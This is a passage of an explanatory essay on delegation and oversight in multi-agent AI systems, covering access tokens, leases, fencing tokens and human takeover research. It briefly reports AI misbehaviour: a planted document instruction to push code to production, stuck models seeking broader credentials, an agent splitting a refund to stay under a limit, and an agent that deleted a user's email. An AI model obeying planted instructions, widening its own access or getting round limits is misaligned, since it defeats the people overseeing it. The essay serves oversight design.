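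The retailer could save the old conversation to a file, but Salle and colleagues found that this did not improve task scores over an ordinary summary. They did not test whether it helped agents keep to their rules. An agent would search the file for a missing rule only if it suspected one was missing, so the file is probably more useful for recovering an order number than a forgotten prohibition.

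## How permission is lost, widened or held twice

Compaction can delete the 200-euro rule from the refund agent's context, but the agent can still pay refunds because software stores the agent's permission separately from its instructions.

### Tokens, scopes and expiry

A program identifies itself to a service with a credential, such as a password or a secret key. If the retailer gave the refund agent a supervisor's password, the agent could do everything the supervisor can. Most systems therefore issue an access token, a string of characters that grants limited permission. (These tokens are unrelated to the tokens of text that a language model reads.) The token's scope lists the permitted actions, and its expiry is the time the permission ends.

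OAuth is the most widely adopted standard for such tokens. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a process in which the account holder consents, an authorization server issues a token that records the consent, scope and duration, and the program presents the token to the service that holds the data. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed in the scope.

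The service checks the token but has no access to the reasoning behind the request. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an MCP server runs a tool call if the token is valid. A subagent that has lost the 200-euro rule can therefore still make a payment that breaks it, unless the payment tool checks the rule itself.

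A permission with a set scope and expiry can still lack a limit on total spending. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways for an agent to exceed its authority: it can use a permission it never received, overspend a budget, or continue after its time has run out. A token for "refunds up to 200 euros" would allow ten refunds of 200 euros each if nobody keeps a running total.

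### Each agent should hold less than the one before

A delegation chain forms when a person authorises an agent, which authorises another. If P stands for everything an actor may do, a sound chain satisfies

P(supervisor) ⊇ P(orchestrator) ⊇ P(payment subagent).

Each agent's set of permissions contains the next agent's, so permission can shrink along the chain but never grow. Engineers call this "attenuation". Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the access a subtask needs, so that an attacker who takes over one subagent can't access the whole system. They also suggest "meta-permissions", which limit what an agent may grant to others. Such limits are useful because an agent may be competent at its own task but unable to judge whether another agent is competent.

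Suppose the supervisor may approve refunds of up to 2,000 euros, while the orchestrator may pay up to 200 per order. The customer with the coffee machine already has 90 of her 260 euros back, so paying the other 170 would take the order over the orchestrator's limit. The orchestrator can't authorise this payment, however it words the brief, because it can't pass on permission it doesn't have. The supervisor has to grant a separate permission for this order. The orchestrator can then give the subagent permission for a single payment of 170 euros to this customer, valid for ten minutes.

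Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, most of which can be combined.

| Type | What it allows | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The agent has all of the supervisor's access |
| Scoped | Some actions or resources | Refunds on one order |
| Conditional | Action while a condition holds | Payment only while an approval is on file |
| Depth-bounded | At most K further handoffs | With K = 0, the subagent can't pass the payment on |
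| Temporal | Action within a time window | Payment before 18:00 |
| Group | Action if enough people agree | Two of three supervisors for refunds over 1,000 euros |

A service can enforce attenuation only if it can tell which of two scopes is narrower. This is easy within one payment system, since a limit of 170 is less than a limit of 200, but it often isn't across systems. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes, so they can't mechanically reject a step that widens permission. Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to whoever writes the policy for each domain.

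### How permission widens

The simplest way to widen permission is to share a credential. According to *AI Identity*, developers who apply ordinary OAuth to agents end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad, static key. Both practices destroy accountability. If the retailer's orchestrator, payment subagent and reporting agent all use one key, the payment log can't show which of them paid, and the retailer can't cut off one without stopping the other two.

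An agent can also use its broad permissions on behalf of someone who has none, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose the payment subagent can refund any order, while another agent only answers questions about deliveries. A customer tells the delivery agent that a supervisor approved her refund yesterday, and the delivery agent forwards this as a request. The payment system issues the refund because the subagent's token is valid and covers refunds, without checking whether the requester is allowed to ask for one.

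Tomašev and colleagues propose reducing this danger by granting access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. A subagent with permission for one order then has little access to misuse if someone deceives it about another.

### Permission that ends too late or covers too little

Revocation means withdrawing permission before it expires. If the retailer discovers that someone has manipulated the orchestrator, it has to cancel the orchestrator's token and every permission the orchestrator has passed on. *Law at the Speed of AI* finds that MCP has no ready mechanism for revoking permissions across a chain of agents. Until its own token expires, a subagent can keep making payments on behalf of an orchestrator that the retailer has already shut down. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers, which would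 invalidate active tokens along the whole chain when a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour.

Very narrow permission has its own risks. An agent that is allowed to start a payment but not to check its status can't find out whether the payment succeeded. In Anthropic's security tests, models that got stuck tended to look for other routes, so an agent that is refused access may look for a credential with broader permissions.

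A system that protects running work also protects work that has gone wrong, so someone needs permission to stop it. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker, ordinary code that checks each action an agent selects before it runs. If another task holds a claim on the same resource and is working normally, the broker allows harmless actions, limits those that would slow the task down, and blocks destructive ones unless the agent has an override for that specific purpose. A blocked agent gets an alternative, an instruction to wait, or notice that it needs an override. A claim becomes stale when its holder is unhealthy, so cleaning up after a crashed refund job is easy. But a job that is paying the wrong customer looks healthy, so the retailer should give the supervisor an override in advance.

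### Two designs for delegation

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026, covers delegation from dividing a task to closing it. The delegating agent keeps splitting the task until somebody can verify each piece, which the researchers call contract-first decomposition. It then matches the pieces to agents or people and agrees with them on boundaries and reporting before work starts. If performance drops, it may replace an agent partway through. A failed subtask can go to another agent automatically if its effects are reversible, but an irreversible, high-stakes failure should stop the work or bring in a person.

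When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't observe C directly. In the framework, B monitors C and sends A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors C, possibly by relying on a certificate from an outside party.

The framework also borrows the "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, meaning the range of instructions that someone who has accepted an authority carries out without critical thought. Tomašev and colleagues say that safety training and system instructions set this zone for current AI systems, and that a model complies with any instruction within it. A small misunderstanding can then pass through every agent in a long chain because none has reason to refuse. For example, an order to refund 170 euros to a customer's card breaks no rule, even if she mentioned earlier that the card was closed.

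They propose "dynamic cognitive friction", in which an agent notices when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and questions the sender or asks a person. The aim is sensible, but the method is untested. Sun and colleagues' experiments partly support it, since a prompt to check for visible authorisation nearly eliminated forbidden actions. But checking for an approval is much easier than noticing that something is odd. An agent that questioned every fifth refund would also give the supervisor a long new queue of requests to review.

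Ibrahim and Li address a narrower problem, which is how to enforce a delegation after someone has made it. Their system stores people, agents, delegations and resources as a graph and consults it at every request. An agent may perform an action on a resource only if there is a person for whom all of the following hold:

- the person may perform that action on that resource;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent;
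- the agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

Ibrahim and Li call the resulting set of permitted resources and conditions the agent's authorization envelope. They prove that the system never authorises an agent without such a person behind it. Because the system evaluates the chain at each request, the same proof implies that removing one delegation cuts off every agent that depended on it, unless another valid chain remains.

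In one example, an agent with permission to read documents opens one that contains a hidden instruction to push a company's code to production. The text may influence the model, but the agent still has no access to the code repository. This protection works only if every action passes through the permission check, and the design assumes one central trust domain that all the agents can reach. A coding agent with legitimate write access could still follow a hidden instruction to write something harmful.

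### What current protocols record

A payment system can trace permission back to the supervisor only if it receives a record of the chain. OAuth token exchange can provide one for a single step, as *AI Identity* explains:

1. The orchestrator sends the authorization server its own credential and the supervisor's token.
2. The server issues a new token with the supervisor in one field, "sub" for subject, and the orchestrator in another, "act" for actor.
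3. The payment system reads both fields and can log that the orchestrator acted for the supervisor.

The standard for this exchange, RFC 8693, allows "act" fields inside other "act" fields, so it can represent a longer chain. But *HDP* (2026) notes that each exchange produces a separate token and requires a reachable authorization server. The standard also doesn't tie the token to a specific human authorisation or record where the token's scope came from in the detail that agents' tasks require. *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format that carries a chain that a service can verify cryptographically.

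MCP uses OAuth for access to protected tools. *AIP* (2026) notes that OAuth authenticates only the last step. If an orchestrator delegates to a specialist and the specialist calls a tool, the tool's server has no record of how the specialist got its authority. A separate protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets agents from different vendors find and message one another. A refund request may pass through A2A, MCP and ordinary web requests on its way to the bank, and no solution that *AIP* surveyed worked with more than one of them.

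| Mechanism | What it carries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | A user's consent, with scope and duration | Which agent is acting, if the agent reuses the user's token |
| OAuth token exchange | The user and the acting agent, with earlier agents nested | The specific human approval and the detailed origin of the scope |
| MCP with OAuth | Permission for one client on one server | The agents before the last step |
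| A2A | Discovery and messages between agents | An identity that continues into MCP and web requests |

*HDP* proposes a token to which each agent adds an entry, so that the token carries the whole history and a service can verify it offline. Refunds could then continue while the authorization server was down. But a service that only checks offline can't detect that the supervisor has since withdrawn her approval. Short expiry times would reduce this risk, though agents would have to renew their permission more often.

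### Two agents in charge of one refund

Two agents can also hold the same permission at once. Pilots guard against this by confirming aloud who has the controls, but an agent that has stopped responding can't confirm a handover.

Distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate over unreliable networks, has long dealt with this problem. The machines often elect a leader, the only one allowed to change certain data. If the leader stops responding, the others need to replace it. But the leader may only be slow, or its messages may be delayed in the network. If the others replace a leader that is still running, both the old leader and the new one may change the data.

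Agents have brought the problem back. *CoAgent* (2026) describes systems such as Claude Code and Kimi Agent Swarm, in which many subagents run in parallel, reading and writing shared files, web pages and settings. It argues that the two classical protocols for preventing conflicts are inadequate for such systems. Agents can run for hours or days, so an agent that locked an order for its whole run would block everyone else from it for that long.

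### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed giving control a time limit. They define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They developed it for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server:

1. A workstation fetches a file and receives a lease of, say, 10 seconds.
2. Five seconds later it can use its copy without asking the server. After 10 seconds it has to check again.
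3. If someone wants to change the file in the meantime, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval.
4. If a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change.

With a 10-second lease, a crashed workstation delays everyone else by at most 10 seconds. Longer leases need fewer renewals but can mean a longer wait after a crash. With Gray and Cheriton's data, a 10-second lease kept the server's load within 5 per cent of what it would have been with a permanent lease.

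The holder has slightly less time than the server grants:

t_holder = max(0, t_server − d − ε)

Here d is the time the lease takes to reach the holder, and ε allows for differences between the two clocks. If the retailer grants agent A a 60-second lease on an order, and d is two seconds and ε is one, A can count on having the lease for 57 seconds. If the server's clock runs too fast or the holder's runs too slow, the holder may continue after the lease has expired on the server.

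Leases can fail even when clocks are accurate. Kleppmann (2016) shows that a program can pause for longer than its lease and then continue without detecting that the lease has expired. Checking the time just before acting doesn't prevent this, because the pause can occur between the check and the action. The request may also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds.

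Long pauses are normal for a language model. *Token Coherence* (2026), which applies leases to agents that share documents, reports that a lease can expire before the model finishes generating, so the system discards a valid change. It gives no formula for how long a lease should last. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that "A lease is not write authority": an expired lease lets the system reassign the work, but it doesn't establish that the previous worker is dead.

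### Fencing tokens

The repair is to number each grant of control and have the protected resource reject old numbers. Kleppmann calls the number a fencing token and gives this example:

1. Client 1 obtains a lease with token 33, then pauses until the lease expires.
2. Client 2 obtains a lease with token 34 and sends a change to the storage server, together with the number.
3. The server makes the change and stores 34 as the highest number it has processed.
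4. Client 1 resumes and sends its own change with token 33. The server rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

Client 1 doesn't have to know that it has lost control, because the server does the checking. Burrows (2006) described the same check at Google in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, before Kleppmann named it. Programmers there sent a count of lock acquisitions with each change and added one if-statement to the file server. For servers that couldn't check numbers, Google's system kept a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder failed. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a 90-second network delay would outlast it. etcd, a database that other programs use for coordination, includes two small demonstration programs that reproduce the expired-lease fault and the repair.

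### Tokens 41 and 42

Suppose the supervisor has approved the remaining 170 euros. Agent A receives a lease on the order with fencing token 41, prepares the payment and stalls while it waits for the model. When the lease expires, Agent B receives the order with token 42 and pays. Then A resumes and also tries to pay.

Without the check, A's access token is still valid, so the payment system pays again and the customer gets 340 euros instead of 170. With the check, the payment system compares 41 with the stored 42 and rejects the payment. A should then reread the order before doing anything else. If its harness instead requests a new lease and retries, A will have token 43 and the second payment will go through.

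Other sequences defeat the check even without a retry.

| Sequence | No check | Fencing check | Fencing check and a record of the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays with 42, then A sends 41 | 340 euros | 170 euros | 170 euros |
| A pays with 41 but stalls before reporting it, then B pays with 42 | 340 euros | 340 euros | 170 euros |
| B receives 42, but A's payment with 41 arrives before B's | 340 euros | 340 euros, unless the payment system looks up the current number | 170 euros |

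Kleppmann's example involves changes to a stored file, where a later version can replace an earlier one, but a second payment adds to the first. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the general point that the end of a lease does not undo an action an agent has already sent, and that a new number is no evidence that the earlier action never happened.

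Single-use permission doesn't solve this either. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent that retries, changes its plan or restarts after a crash can obtain a fresh token for the same action. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep a lasting record of the action, the user's confirmation and how many executions remain. In tests, the paper's CapLease system prevented duplicate effects when the receiving service was idempotent, meaning it treated a repeated request as the same request. An ordinary server that kept equally complete records did just as well, so the record matters more than the design of the token.

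A record of paid refunds prevents all three double payments in the table, but the fencing token is still needed in case the decision has changed. Suppose B discovers that the customer never returned the machine and enters a refusal in the payment system under token 42. A check for duplicates would let A's late payment through, because it would be the first on this order since the supervisor's approval, but the fencing check would stop it.

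### Permission without understanding

Agent B can pass all these checks and still get the refund wrong, because a token shows that an agent has permission, not that it understands the case. If the customer told A that her card was closed and A never recorded it, B will send the money to the closed card with a valid access token, the latest fencing token and the supervisor's approval.

The usual reply is that permission only has to limit the damage. One mistaken payment of 170 euros to a known customer is tolerable, but a misinformed agent with access to every order could make thousands. This is a good reason to use narrow tokens, although they don't ensure that a customer who is waiting for her money receives it.

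Checks also add a delay, but it is small compared with the seconds a model takes to write a request. Ibrahim and Li timed their checks on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relations. The median check took less than seven milliseconds in every scenario. Adding agents and delegations raised the median by at most 32 per cent, but the mean more than doubled in the largest scenarios because a few checks were slow.

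Waiting for a person takes far longer. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and requiring approval where the stakes are high. They also describe a "complexity floor", below which a task is so short, predictable and unimportant that elaborate delegation would take more effort than the task is worth. The retailer's limit follows similar reasoning. Customers with small claims don't have to wait for a supervisor, and the retailer accepts that the agent will sometimes pay 40 euros it shouldn't have.

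## From an AI system back to a person

Because of the 200-euro limit, some refunds will reach a supervisor. When the coffee machine case appears on her screen, the agent has been working on it for two days and she has not worked on it at all. She has the authority to refuse the payment, but her ability to judge it depends on how much she can learn in the time available and on how months of correct refunds have affected her attention.

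### Why people lose the picture while automation works

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the same operator to supervise it and handle whatever they could not automate. The remaining tasks tend to be the hard ones. The operator also gets worse at them, because skills fade without practice and people are bad at watching for rare events.

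Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in an experiment published in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task, either unaided or with an expert system that did some or all of the work. Then the expert system failed, and they had to decide alone. People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide than people who had worked unaided, and they understood the situation less well. They had still perceived the basic data but had not worked out what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from active to passive processing, and found that the loss depended on how much of the decision people had still made themselves.

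Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It suggests that a screen showing the supervisor every refund as it happens would do little for her comprehension. Passi and Singh expect the same problem with AI agents. They argue that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

### The steps of a takeover

Automated driving is the best-measured case. With partial automation, the car steers and brakes while the driver keeps watching the road; with conditional automation, the driver may do something else but has to take over on request. In both, a takeover involves roughly the same steps as the supervisor's decision.

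| Step | Driver | Refund supervisor | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A tone or voice asks the driver to take control | The case enters her queue | No warning, because the system has not detected the problem |
| Attention | Looks up at the road | Opens the case | Looks at the wrong part of the scene |
| Understanding | Realises that the lane ahead is blocked | Connects the earlier 90 euros with this machine | Sees the fact and misses its meaning |
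| Decision | Brakes or changes lane | Approves, reduces or refuses the refund | Accepts whatever the system proposes |
| Action | Completes the manoeuvre | Records the decision and stops any pending payment | Acts too late |

It is hard to say when a takeover is complete, because the steps overlap and a driver can grip the wheel before understanding the situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found two conventions. Some researchers measure takeover time up to the first physical sign of readiness, such as hands back on the wheel, while others measure up to the first conscious input. Liang et al. prefer the second, partly because the time drivers need to get physically ready hardly varies between scenarios and the reaction may be mostly reflex.

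Researchers infer that a driver's input is conscious if it turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. A startled driver could do either without knowing why. Published takeover times are therefore best treated as a minimum for the time a driver needs to understand the situation.

Watching a driver's eyes does not prove that the driver is aware of the situation either. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes tests by Victor and colleagues in which drivers failed to respond to a hazard with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In other experiments, drivers overlooked changes to traffic signs even when told to look for them. A log showing that the supervisor opened every page of a case would be similarly weak evidence that she understood it.

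People's own reports can mislead too. In *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study by Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), drivers rated their performance higher and their effort lower when they did a memory task before the takeover than when they had no task, but they completed the manoeuvre no faster.

### How much time drivers need

Liang and colleagues report that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over in 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds in 520 cases from the literature, where study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allows only the average time will give too little time to many of the people who need the most help.

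The review therefore divides the time budget, meaning the time between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The takeover time has to be predicted for the driver and the situation. The buffer covers errors in that prediction and gives the driver time to stabilise the car. Across ten studies that recommended a budget, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so most of the recommended budget came after the driver had responded.

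A time budget of seven seconds is common in experiments, but two studies in the review suggest that this is too short for many drivers. Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the budget grows, then slowly decline because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The evidence for the improvement is better than for the decline. In seven of the 11 studies tabulated in the review, the recommended budget was the longest one tested, and in an eighth it was longer than any tested, so those experiments could not have found a point at which more time stopped helping.

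Azimi and colleagues found that the time drivers needed to clear a hazard after taking over depended on the hazard. Their 38 drivers each took over six times after a spoken request, either because a pedestrian had walked into the road or because a crashed car blocked a lane. Without a secondary task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crashed car. A conversation or a memory task beforehand made no significant difference to these times. But timing began with the driver's first input, so it would have missed any delay in noticing the request, which is the most likely effect of distraction.

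The reasoning about slow cases also applies to a supervisor at a desk, although these times in seconds do not apply directly. If the retailer staffs for the average case, the supervisor will have too little time for the customer who has already received 90 euros, whose machine was itself a replacement, and who says a colleague promised her the full amount by phone.

### When no warning comes

The figures above apply only when the system detects that it needs help. In a silent failure it doesn't, and the person has to notice the problem without an alert.

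In an experiment by Feldhütter, Härtwig and colleagues (2018), cited by Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 75 per cent of participants failed to prevent their car from leaving its lane after the automation switched off without warning. The researchers were studying whether drivers know which mode the car is in when it changes from conditional to partial automation. Because the drivers had no warning, the figure does not show how often drivers fail when a car asks them to take over.

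Drivers did much better in another silent-failure experiment. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator in which the car six times failed to detect a hazard or planned a path into it. Drivers took over in about 85 per cent of the events analysed. They had all practised on one such failure beforehand, which may explain part of the difference. In the study described in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial also included a silent failure, and the researchers told drivers that the system might make errors leading to collisions. Participants in such studies expect trouble, unlike a supervisor whose agent has been right 500 times in a row, although the supervisor also has more at stake than someone in a simulator.

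At the retailer, a silent failure might begin when the agent, after an update, starts paying a 260-euro refund as two refunds of 130 euros. If the payment tool checks each payment separately, neither exceeds the limit and no case reaches the supervisor. She could notice only that her queue has become shorter, and she might welcome that.

### What reaches the supervisor

When a case arrives, the supervisor may get the agent's full record, a summary the agent wrote, or only a request for approval, and each of these has its own weakness.

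The full record is usually too long for a person taking over to read. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them. A supervisor with 40 such cases a day would need 20 hours, and she would still have to work out which messages mattered.

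A summary is short enough to read, but the agent writes it from its own understanding of the case. If compaction has removed the 90 euros from the agent's context, the summary will omit them too, and the supervisor will be relying on the agent's own account to check its mistake. Asking the agent to explain its reasoning is of limited help, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, as Passi and Singh point out.

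A person who is only asked to approve an action has to do the least work and gains the least understanding of the situation. When OpenAI announced its agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and they can interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh object that a pause button only helps someone who knows what the agent has done and when to press it. Even someone who recognises the problem may be too slow to stop the agent, as Summer Yue found when her OpenClaw agent was deleting her email.

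Suppose the supervisor sees this request:

> Customer has returned a coffee machine bought for 260 euros. Return received and checked. Approve refund of 260 euros?

Every statement in it is true. She will probably approve it, and the customer will end up with 350 euros for a 260-euro machine.

### What the fruit flies showed

Passi and Singh base their argument on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The research institute Data & Society published the work in July 2026. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists give coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, then check whether a scientist would accept how the agents did them. They examine the outputs and logs after each run and do not watch the agents live.

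In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

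Another task shows how a good check can still miss an error. The agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher began with a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. He can see in a few seconds if they don't, which means something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot will still look plausible if every label is shifted by one frame. An agent can cause this shift by moving data between the programming languages Python, which numbers data from 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it from 1, without adjusting for the difference.

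The refund supervisor could have a similar check. If her screen showed the order's price beside the total of all its refunds, including the proposed one, she would see that the total of 350 exceeded the price of 260 and know that something was wrong. It would not show her that the agent was about to pay the wrong customer.

From this work and earlier research, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight:

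- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of its actions and intermediate steps, in a form that the person can interpret.
- **Control** over its tools, data and permitted actions.
- **Intervention** in time to pause, correct or undo its work.

Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems studied, builders mostly emphasised intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did. A supervisor with an approve button can intervene but has not been given a way to observe the agent.

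The fieldwork cannot show how often people approve bad work, because it covers specialists who had designed the tasks and had time to review the runs afterwards. If anything, this limitation strengthens the point about the flies, because a benchmark comes with an expected answer, unlike a refund request.

The retailer could measure its own rate as the driving experiments did, by occasionally inserting test cases that the supervisor ought to refuse, with the payment disabled, and counting how many she approves. If she approves most of them, the approval step is giving the retailer little protection. The retailer should tell supervisors that test cases exist, which will make them somewhat more alert. It should use the results to improve the screen before it blames anyone.

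### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Earlier warning has the most support. Driving studies consistently find that very short time budgets produce worse takeovers, though they disagree about the best length. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes software that simulates what the car is about to do, identifies situations it could not handle and requests a takeover in advance. An equivalent for the refund agent would be easier to build, because the price of the machine is known from the first message. The harness could alert the supervisor as soon as the customer asks for more than 200 euros, so that she does not first see the case after two days of argument. Too many early alerts would have the same effect as false alarms on the road, so the harness should send them only for cases likely to need her.

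The evidence on explanations is mixed. Wang and colleagues showed some drivers boxes around the objects the car had detected, some the path it planned to take, some both, and some neither.

| Display | Awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 points higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
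| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Showing drivers the car's plan raised their trust in it even though it was failing. Drivers were also less aware with the plan and the boxes together than with the boxes alone. No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over successfully. Drivers with higher awareness succeeded more often, and the researchers infer that the displays can help by raising awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so they may have rated it higher because they had just avoided a collision, which is the circularity that critics of the concept complain about.

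If the pattern holds for agents, the request to the supervisor should contain the facts the agent relied on, ideally copied from the database by ordinary code, and put less emphasis on the agent's recommendation. The supervisor could then see the missing 90 euros as a difference between the agent's facts and the payment record. Wiehr and colleagues proposed comparing a bare signal with an earlier request, an explanation afterwards, and both together. A designer would want that comparison, but their paper has no results.

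The evidence for returning control in stages is indirect. In a staged return, the supervisor might first decide whether the customer is owed anything, then set the amount, and then release the payment, while the agent handles the rest of the case. Endsley and Kiris's results favour this design because they suggest that taking part in decisions preserves understanding. However, a staged return slows every case, and the supervisor and the agent both hold some control during the transition, so the retailer has to specify which of them may release payments.

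A safe stopping state, in which the system can remain for as long as nobody responds, requires the least of the person. Liang and colleagues note that a conditionally automated car starts fallback actions such as slowing down when it requests a takeover. For the refund agent, the safe state is an unpaid refund in the supervisor's queue, with no subagent still permitted to pay it and a message telling the customer to expect a decision. If the supervisor does not answer, the case must stay there and not be approved automatically after, say, an hour, because she has not agreed to the refund.

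Stopping is safe only at certain points. Suppose the agent halts after sending a courier to collect the machine. The customer then has neither the machine nor the money, and her position worsens the longer the supervisor takes. The harness should therefore ask for approval before the courier goes, or be able to cancel the collection.

### Should anyone rely on takeover?

The evidence from driving supports a strong objection to relying on human takeover for safety. People take over badly when the warning is short, and may not respond at all when there is none. A short or missing warning is likely when automation meets a situation its designers didn't foresee. Passi and Singh similarly argue that builders and deployers rely on users to keep the system safe without giving them what they need to do so, and that such users are better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. Wiehr and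 colleagues add that planning ahead can sometimes avoid the handover, because the car may find another route. A retailer that accepts this objection would put the limit in the payment tool, cap the agent's total daily payments, and not rely on a supervisor's vigilance.

The reply is that some decisions need a person however good the software is. The retailer set the 200-euro limit so that somebody would consider whether a customer whose replacement machine also broke deserves more than the policy allows, and could phone her to ask. A payment tool that enforces the limit cannot decide when to make an exception. Removing the supervisor from routine cases would also leave her with less practice for the difficult ones, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

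Both arguments can be right, because a decision can need a person without being urgent. The supervisor, unlike a driver, can decide about the coffee machine tomorrow morning, with the payment record open and the agent stopped. The retailer should therefore send her questions that can wait, and build the system to stop without her when something can't wait.

Some mistakes will still fall within the limits and go unreported by the agents, such as the pairs of 130-euro refunds. A supervisor watching a live feed would probably miss them. She has a better chance of catching them if she picks 20 paid refunds at random each week, including small ones, and reconstructs each from the order and payment records before reading the agent's account. This would also keep her in practice.

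## How handoffs between software differ from handovers between people

If the supervisor goes off duty before deciding the coffee machine case, she has to hand it over to a colleague. Hospitals, power stations and flying schools have long experience with such transfers, and hospitals have measured the effects of improving them. One simple view is that software handoffs are safer, because a program can copy everything a person would have to remember. Another is that agents should adopt the protocols that already work for people.

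### A fixed format in nine hospitals

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of I-PASS, a format that residents (doctors in specialist training) used to hand over patients at shift changes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

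Children's wards in nine North American hospitals recorded errors for six months, introduced the handover program over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that could not have been prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

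Every hospital received the program, so the trial could only compare results at each one before and after. Errors fell significantly in six of the nine. Handovers also became more complete in the other three, so more complete handovers do not guarantee fewer errors. The program also included workshops, role play, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, and Starmer and colleagues could not tell which parts mattered most.

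A later study of orthopaedic surgery was less encouraging. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months after the intervention. Readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. A study of this size could miss a modest effect on rare complications, but improved handover documents are weaker evidence of safer care than a drop in injuries would be.

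### Control rooms and dispatch centres

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handover strategies in 422 hours of observations at space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto.

The observed handovers were all face-to-face conversations in which the incoming person could ask questions. Incoming staff also examined the system themselves. At the nuclear plants, they reviewed the control panel displays and alarms, which they called walking the board. Mission controllers passed on their views on possible changes of plan as well as the facts. One outgoing controller passed on the view that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry, so the next controller could defend that position if somebody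 reopened the question.

In handovers between people, staff could see who was in charge. At the nuclear plants, the incoming operator took the outgoing operator's seat. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the outgoing dispatcher had handed over, because plugging in signalled taking control.

The observers never saw staff use a fixed order of topics or read-back, in which the receiver repeats information to confirm they heard it correctly. I-PASS includes both. Staff in these workplaces may not have needed them because they could question each other and check the displays, but the study did not measure whether any strategy reduced errors. The observers had taken their notes for other purposes, so they may have missed some uses of these strategies.

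### Who has the aircraft

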